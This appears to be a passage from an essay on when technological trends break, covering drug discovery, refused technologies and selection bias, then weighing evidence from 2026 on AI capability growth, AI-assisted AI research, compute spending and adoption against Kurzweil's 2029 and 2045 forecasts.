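Jumps were much more common in trends for features such as a ship's size, which is only part of what makes a ship useful. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. In aviation, record speeds diverged sharply from the speeds at which passengers flew. After a British research aircraft set a new record in 1956, the speed record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before, but airliner speeds reached a lasting plateau two years after the British record.

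AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 32 percent of the trends it studied. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this figure is a loose upper limit for technology in general. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, with big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would pass a stricter test, as the post supposes, the share falls to 8 percent.

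### Drug discovery

Drug research became steadily less productive for sixty years, while DNA sequencing, chemical screening and other research methods became far cheaper or more powerful. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards.

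A popular explanation is that researchers have already found the easy drugs. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) points out that this explanation can be circular, because people often judge how easy a drug was to find by how little the search cost. The explanation also understates how difficult the early discoveries were.

Scannell puts more weight on the industry's past success. When a patent expires, cheap copies called generics appear, and any new drug for the same disease has to beat them. Generics have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent now. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

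For many of those diseases, laboratory tests are poor at predicting which drugs will work in people. Testing a hundred times as many compounds helps little if the test picks the wrong ones. Animal tests for bacterial infections predicted results in patients well, but companies had less reason to look for more antibiotics once they had the ones those tests helped to find.

The decline stopped around 2010. Annual US drug approvals had stayed at about 20 to 30, then roughly doubled. Genetic methods helped researchers match drugs to the causes of rare diseases and build better laboratory models of them. But the recovery was small compared with the earlier fall. Each new drug also has fewer eligible patients now, so the benefit to patients has grown less than the number of approvals.

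Neither of the usual explanations for a stall fits drug discovery very well. The old drugs still work, and patients still want better ones. Developing new drugs became expensive partly because earlier successes had raised the standard for them.

### Technologies people refused

People sometimes stop a technology on purpose. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harms to others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from three of these cases.

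- **Geoengineering**, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the experiments needed to test it.
- **Nuclear power** faces bans in some countries and costly rules in others.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

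In all three cases, social disapproval discouraged people from going ahead. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Refusal can then reinforce itself. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but opposition to experiments is one reason for the lack of evidence.

Nuclear power is a weaker example of a refused technology. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight, but studies of building sites also found bad management and expensive design changes. AI Impacts also acknowledges that, for refused technologies in general, the companies and governments involved might not have captured much of the benefit, in which case they gave up less than the totals suggest.

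AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more possible refusals that the group has not investigated, including airships and genetically modified crops. It lists AI winters separately, as possible failures to pursue something profitable.

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate how often governments and companies hold back from developing or using a technology, because they remember weapons that exist more easily than ones nobody built. He counts nuclear weapons programmes in 31 to 38 countries, including some that governments only considered, and most ended without a lasting arsenal. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed Parliament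 had banned them.

The motives for abandoning a technology are often unclear. Maas's list of about 160 cases includes DARPA's decision to end its Strategic Computing programme, but most of the programme's AI projects had performed poorly. Ending it looks more like giving up on a disappointing technology than refusing a promising one. Maas recognises the difficulty and has said that many of the cases still need much more study. The list shows that refusal is possible, but not yet how often it was the main cause of a stall.

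### Selection bias in both directions

Databases of technological progress tend to over-represent technologies that lasted. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year in their data. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. The accuracy they report therefore applies only to technologies that turned out to improve, and would probably have been lower if they had included every technology that looked promising at the time.

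We cannot conclude from these 13 that a fifth of technologies stall. American corn is one of them because its price fluctuated too much to show a clear trend, although yields kept rising. Some of the other records covered only nine or ten years.

Singh and colleagues kept only groups with at least 100 patents, which excludes many ideas that inventors tried and soon abandoned. Drug research has a related bias, because companies attract attention after a success, which is partly luck, and their later results tend to fall back towards the average. Scannell warns that a sample of well-known companies will therefore seem to become less productive even if the whole industry does not.

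Critics of exponential trends make the opposite mistake when they treat famous failures such as Concorde as typical. Few people write about the steady improvement of polyethylene, whose cost fell by up to 10 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data.

A fairer sample would start with a list of promising technologies that engineers wrote before they knew which would succeed. A list from 1960 might include transistors and solar cells alongside supersonic airliners, breeder reactors and machine translation. Researchers could then follow every item, even the abandoned ones, and count how many kept improving at the rate their supporters expected. None of these studies used this method, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a promising trend breaks.

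## What the record implies for forecasts of machine intelligence

A forecast that machine intelligence will arrive by a certain year can mean that AI systems will be able to do certain work by then, that people will be using them for it, or that the economy will have changed as a result. The records of computing power per dollar, airliner speed and AI research before 2012 bear on the first claim. Electric motors and nuclear power bear on the second, because they show how slowly a working technology can spread and how institutions can stop it. American factory productivity bears on the third. An engineer who predicted in 1885 that electric motors would transform factories would have been right, but the gains took about forty years to arrive.

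### Kurzweil's dates and his record

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. The 2029 prediction is only about what AI can do, and a bet he made in 2002 will test it. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a long version of the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges question a computer and several people by text and try to pick out the computer. The 2045 prediction also depends on what people choose to use, since they would have to accept devices that link their brains to computers.

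Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions came true, and his admirers often cite the figure. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis breaks it down as 115 correct out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited as evidence and got 7 percent. Near misses explain little of the difference, because Kurzweil's own score would still be 78 percent without them. Most of the gap must come from how strictly each grader read the predictions, and perhaps from differences between the lists.

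Neither percentage means much unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions. Luu's analysis of particular errors is more useful. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year, so that remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. The actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not accelerating. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date back 18 years, to 2029.

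Luu's broader criticism is that Kurzweil studies the shape of a curve and neglects the mechanism behind it. Chip engineers expected the end of Dennard scaling while Kurzweil was still predicting faster growth. But his 2029 date for human-level AI, which he has kept since 1999, has held up much better than his date for life expectancy. AI has advanced quickly even though computing power per dollar fell years behind his formula. Companies made up for the shortfall by spending far more on computing than his price-performance curve required.

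### The trend in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each AI model. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage growth is meaningless, but we can compare how fast the score rose in different periods. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

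The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Kurzweil's theory predicts that new methods will speed up a trend, though this one was a new way of training and running models, not a new kind of hardware.

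METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with more natural units. It estimates how long a programming task takes a person if an AI model can complete it half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
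| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, task length doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very noisy, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Even at 5 hours, the doubling time after o1 would be just under five months, which is still an acceleration, though errors in the earlier estimates could weaken that conclusion.

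These tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The tests may therefore be a poor guide to when AI can do a whole job, even if they record acceleration well.

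METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates overall that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

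In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The evidence against that reading comes from unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show others how to go faster. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

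### The fall in pretraining loss

A second possible break appears in an earlier stage of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its average loss over n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' loss, a measure of prediction error, on the company's own code, which it kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

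Most of that improvement is recent. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of models and datasets, would suggest a slowdown. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI may have changed how it splits text into tokens during this period.

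The flat years had an explanation other than a limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and how GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Companies had run short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models, so some of the 2026 drop in loss may be catch-up. Someone who watched only the loss would have concluded that AI had stalled between 2023 and 2025, but reasoning models were raising the capability index faster than before.

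### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies now report that AI is helping to design AI, a more direct form of the feedback in Kurzweil's theory. Anthropic says that since August its Claude models have led 26 percent of its AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI, but warns that this figure is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

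Individual gains at Anthropic are much larger than the company's overall gain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, though METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Staff also merged eight times as much code per day in early 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. These figures can fit with a modest overall speed-up, because the slowest part of the work limits the whole. If AI made 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would move only twice as fast.

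A public contest offers some evidence against strong feedback. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and in 82 steps they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best two improved it by about 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent, so $10,000 spent on human work would have bought roughly 4 percent. METR (2026) chose a problem that people had already optimised heavily because success on it would be more informative about real research. The models in that test were older than those behind the Anthropic findings.

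In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives general reasons to expect feedback to weaken. Good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress can stall at whichever step is slowest, such as running experiments, even if every other step gets faster. In many fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Lighthill made a similar point about search in 1973.

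The first of these reasons is compatible with acceleration. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in chip research over a period when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about nineteen times, so each doubling required roughly 16 percent more research effort to keep growth constant. If each doubling had itself raised effective research effort by more than 16 percent, growth would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. The disagreement is over whether AI's help with research grows faster than the difficulty of research.

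At Anthropic, AI's help to researchers evidently grew faster in the past year than the difficulty of the research. Across many fields, research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so at that rate a doubling of effective effort would offset 13 years of rising difficulty. But difficulty probably rises much faster in AI, because the field uses up its easy improvements more quickly. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the growth in AI's help with the growth in difficulty. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the review.

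Thorstad's point about linear gains is hard to test because whether gains look linear depends on the scale. The same models improve almost linearly on Epoch AI's index but exponentially on METR's measure of task length. His argument also concerns growth sustained until machines are far more intelligent than people, so a year or two of acceleration cannot refute it. But the recent data are evidence against the expectation that rising difficulty would already have slowed AI. According to Zvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

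It is still unclear how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself. OpenAI attributes its steep fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. METR's estimate of 80 percent could still be right, since it covers another company and a different measure, but OpenAI's account makes that figure look uncertain for the whole industry.

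### Money, chips and power

According to Globaia, AI compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys grows 49 percent a year, a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.4 has to come mostly from buying more chips or using them for longer. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow at 49 percent a year, and a hundredfold increase would take more than eleven years instead of about three.

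Spending is still rising quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), up from about $410 billion in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their spending to $4.3 trillion a year. The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

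Investors have become less willing to ignore this. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise new money, though they do not by themselves stop anyone building.

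The Depression offers limited reassurance. American manufacturers hired more researchers throughout the 1930s, and technology kept advancing. But a research department then was cheap compared with the factories around it, whereas AI research itself requires factory-like investment in data centres. However, AI companies now earn more of their own money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

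Physical supply could also limit growth. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic, though every three years might be feasible. Expensive memory also raises the cost of whatever companies build. But in a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each of the limits on compute, power and data up to 2030.

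That study predates the local votes of November 2026. American voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The nuclear case suggests that such opposition can stall an industry in one country while it grows in others. Data centres are easier to move than reactors because a model trained in one place can serve users almost anywhere. Local bans are therefore more likely to raise costs than to end the trend.

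Developers might also deliberately slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can monitor their models better. Governments and companies have held back technologies before, but here each company would be giving up a lead it believes is very valuable. The others would also need a way to check that it had slowed down.

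### Use and its effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage. Before a hospital can rely on an AI system for diagnosis, for example, developers have to make it dependable, doctors have to learn its weaknesses, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes. Better benchmark scores do little to shorten these steps.

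Their critics include Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that people are already using AI at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. More importantly, they argue, AI companies can immediately use AI in their own research, so capability could advance rapidly while the rest of the economy is still adapting. Members of both camps later agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if it came soon. Much of their dispute about diffusion was therefore about future capability.

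So far, individuals have adopted AI much faster than businesses. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), only a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

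Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, but a business may have to change its software, procedures and jobs to benefit from AI, much as a factory had to move its machines to benefit from electric motors. Electric motors drove a quarter of American factory machinery in 1909, but factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. AI is probably at an earlier stage than a comparison of adoption rates suggests, since a business counts as a user even if it applies AI to a small part of its work.

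AI's economic effects are harder to find than its users. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Since 2019, American output per hour has grown at close to its long-run average rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits these figures well, but so does any other theory in which large effects have not yet appeared.

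Some effects don't depend on wide adoption. A mathematician can use a correct proof no matter how many businesses use the program that found it. AI research is the most important example, because the companies that build the best models are also their most intensive users. If METR is right about Anthropic, the speed-up there depends little on how quickly hospitals or banks adopt AI. A factory that made electric motors might have used them earlier than other factories, but its motors could not help to design the next ones.

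### Rival views of history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest mainly on different views of history, and that technical knowledge cannot settle them. It divides the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, with strong and weak forms of each. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak sceptics such as Modis also forecast from long-run curves but expect the curves to level off. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

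In their account, everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far back a forecaster should look for trends, and whether innovation will outpace obstacles. Progress stagnates if obstacles grow faster than innovations, stays steady if the two grow together, and accelerates, as Kurzweil expects, if innovations grow faster.

Long-run curves have produced bad forecasts both of accelerating growth and of growth leveling off. The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output into a general law of acceleration, and in 1909 he predicted that the pace of change would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but it is now around 92 percent. Fisher and Severini object that an S-curve suits a quantity with a natural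 maximum, such as a share of the population, but nobody knows the maximum for technology as a whole.

They also suspect that surveys of experts can make these assumptions look like evidence. The surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) drew most of their respondents from conferences organised by the people running the polls, and people who think human-level AI is an important subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Belief can then affect the outcome, because companies and governments that are convinced such AI is coming have a reason to race to build it first.

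Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that reach back to the Big Bang or forward to 2045, where the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. But they go too far when they say that their questions can't be answered scientifically. We can partly measure whether innovation is outpacing its obstacles, at least over a few years. Greenblatt and METR's researchers could disagree about the size of the speed-up in 2026 without holding different philosophies of history, and better data narrowed their disagreement. We can't tell from those data whether the acceleration will last, so forecasts of that still depend on assumptions about history.

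### The chance that a trend survives

A simple calculation shows what the possibility of a break does to a forecast. Suppose the chance of a downward break is h each year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance that the trend survives n years without such a break is

(1 − h)ⁿ

A trend with a 5 percent chance of breaking each year has a 77 percent chance of surviving for five years, and one with a 10 percent chance of breaking each year has a 59 percent chance. The table also gives the chances of surviving from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029 and to the end of 2045.

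| Yearly chance of a downward break | 3 years (to 2029) | 5 years | 19 years (to 2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 68% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 38% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 14% |

A forecast for 2045 that needs an unbroken trend is much more fragile than a forecast for 2029, which can tolerate a fairly high risk of a break. Small differences in h matter a great deal for the 2045 forecast.

The value of h is hard to estimate. A trend's own history is weak evidence, because even if h were 26 percent, one trend in twenty would last ten years without a break. A ten-year run is therefore compatible with almost any value from zero to about a quarter. Data from other technologies are of limited help because the available samples leave out many promising ideas that failed early. The estimate also depends on the measure. The trend in CPU performance per dollar broke downward twice between 2000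 and 2022, or in about 9 percent of years, while Kurzweil's chart of the best machines shows no such breaks.

The value of h is also unlikely to stay constant. It rises as a technology approaches a physical limit or as its costs outgrow what investors will pay, and it may fall when a new method appears. AI companies' spending is growing too fast to continue for many years, so a constant h estimated from calmer periods would probably be too low for compute growth. But if AI-assisted research keeps finding more efficient methods, capability growth could slow less than compute growth.

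Trends also break upward. If the yearly chance of a downward break is h, the yearly chance of an upward break is u, and at most one break can happen in a year, the chance that the old trend continues unchanged for n years is (1 − h − u)ⁿ. With h and u both at 5 percent, the chance of no break in five years is 59 percent, and the chance of no downward break is 77 percent. Someone who considers only stalls will systematically forecast too late. The capability index turned upward in 2024, and progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up again since late 2025.

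A slowdown delays a forecast date more than a comparable speedup advances it. Suppose a capability is ten years away at the current pace. If the pace doubles after two years, the capability arrives in year six, four years early. If the pace halves after two years, it arrives in year eighteen, eight years late. So even when the central forecast is accurate, the range of possible dates should extend further after it than before it. For Kurzweil's first date, three more years at twice the pace of 2024–2025 would bring six years' worth of progress at that pace, while three years at half the pace would bring eighteen months' worth.
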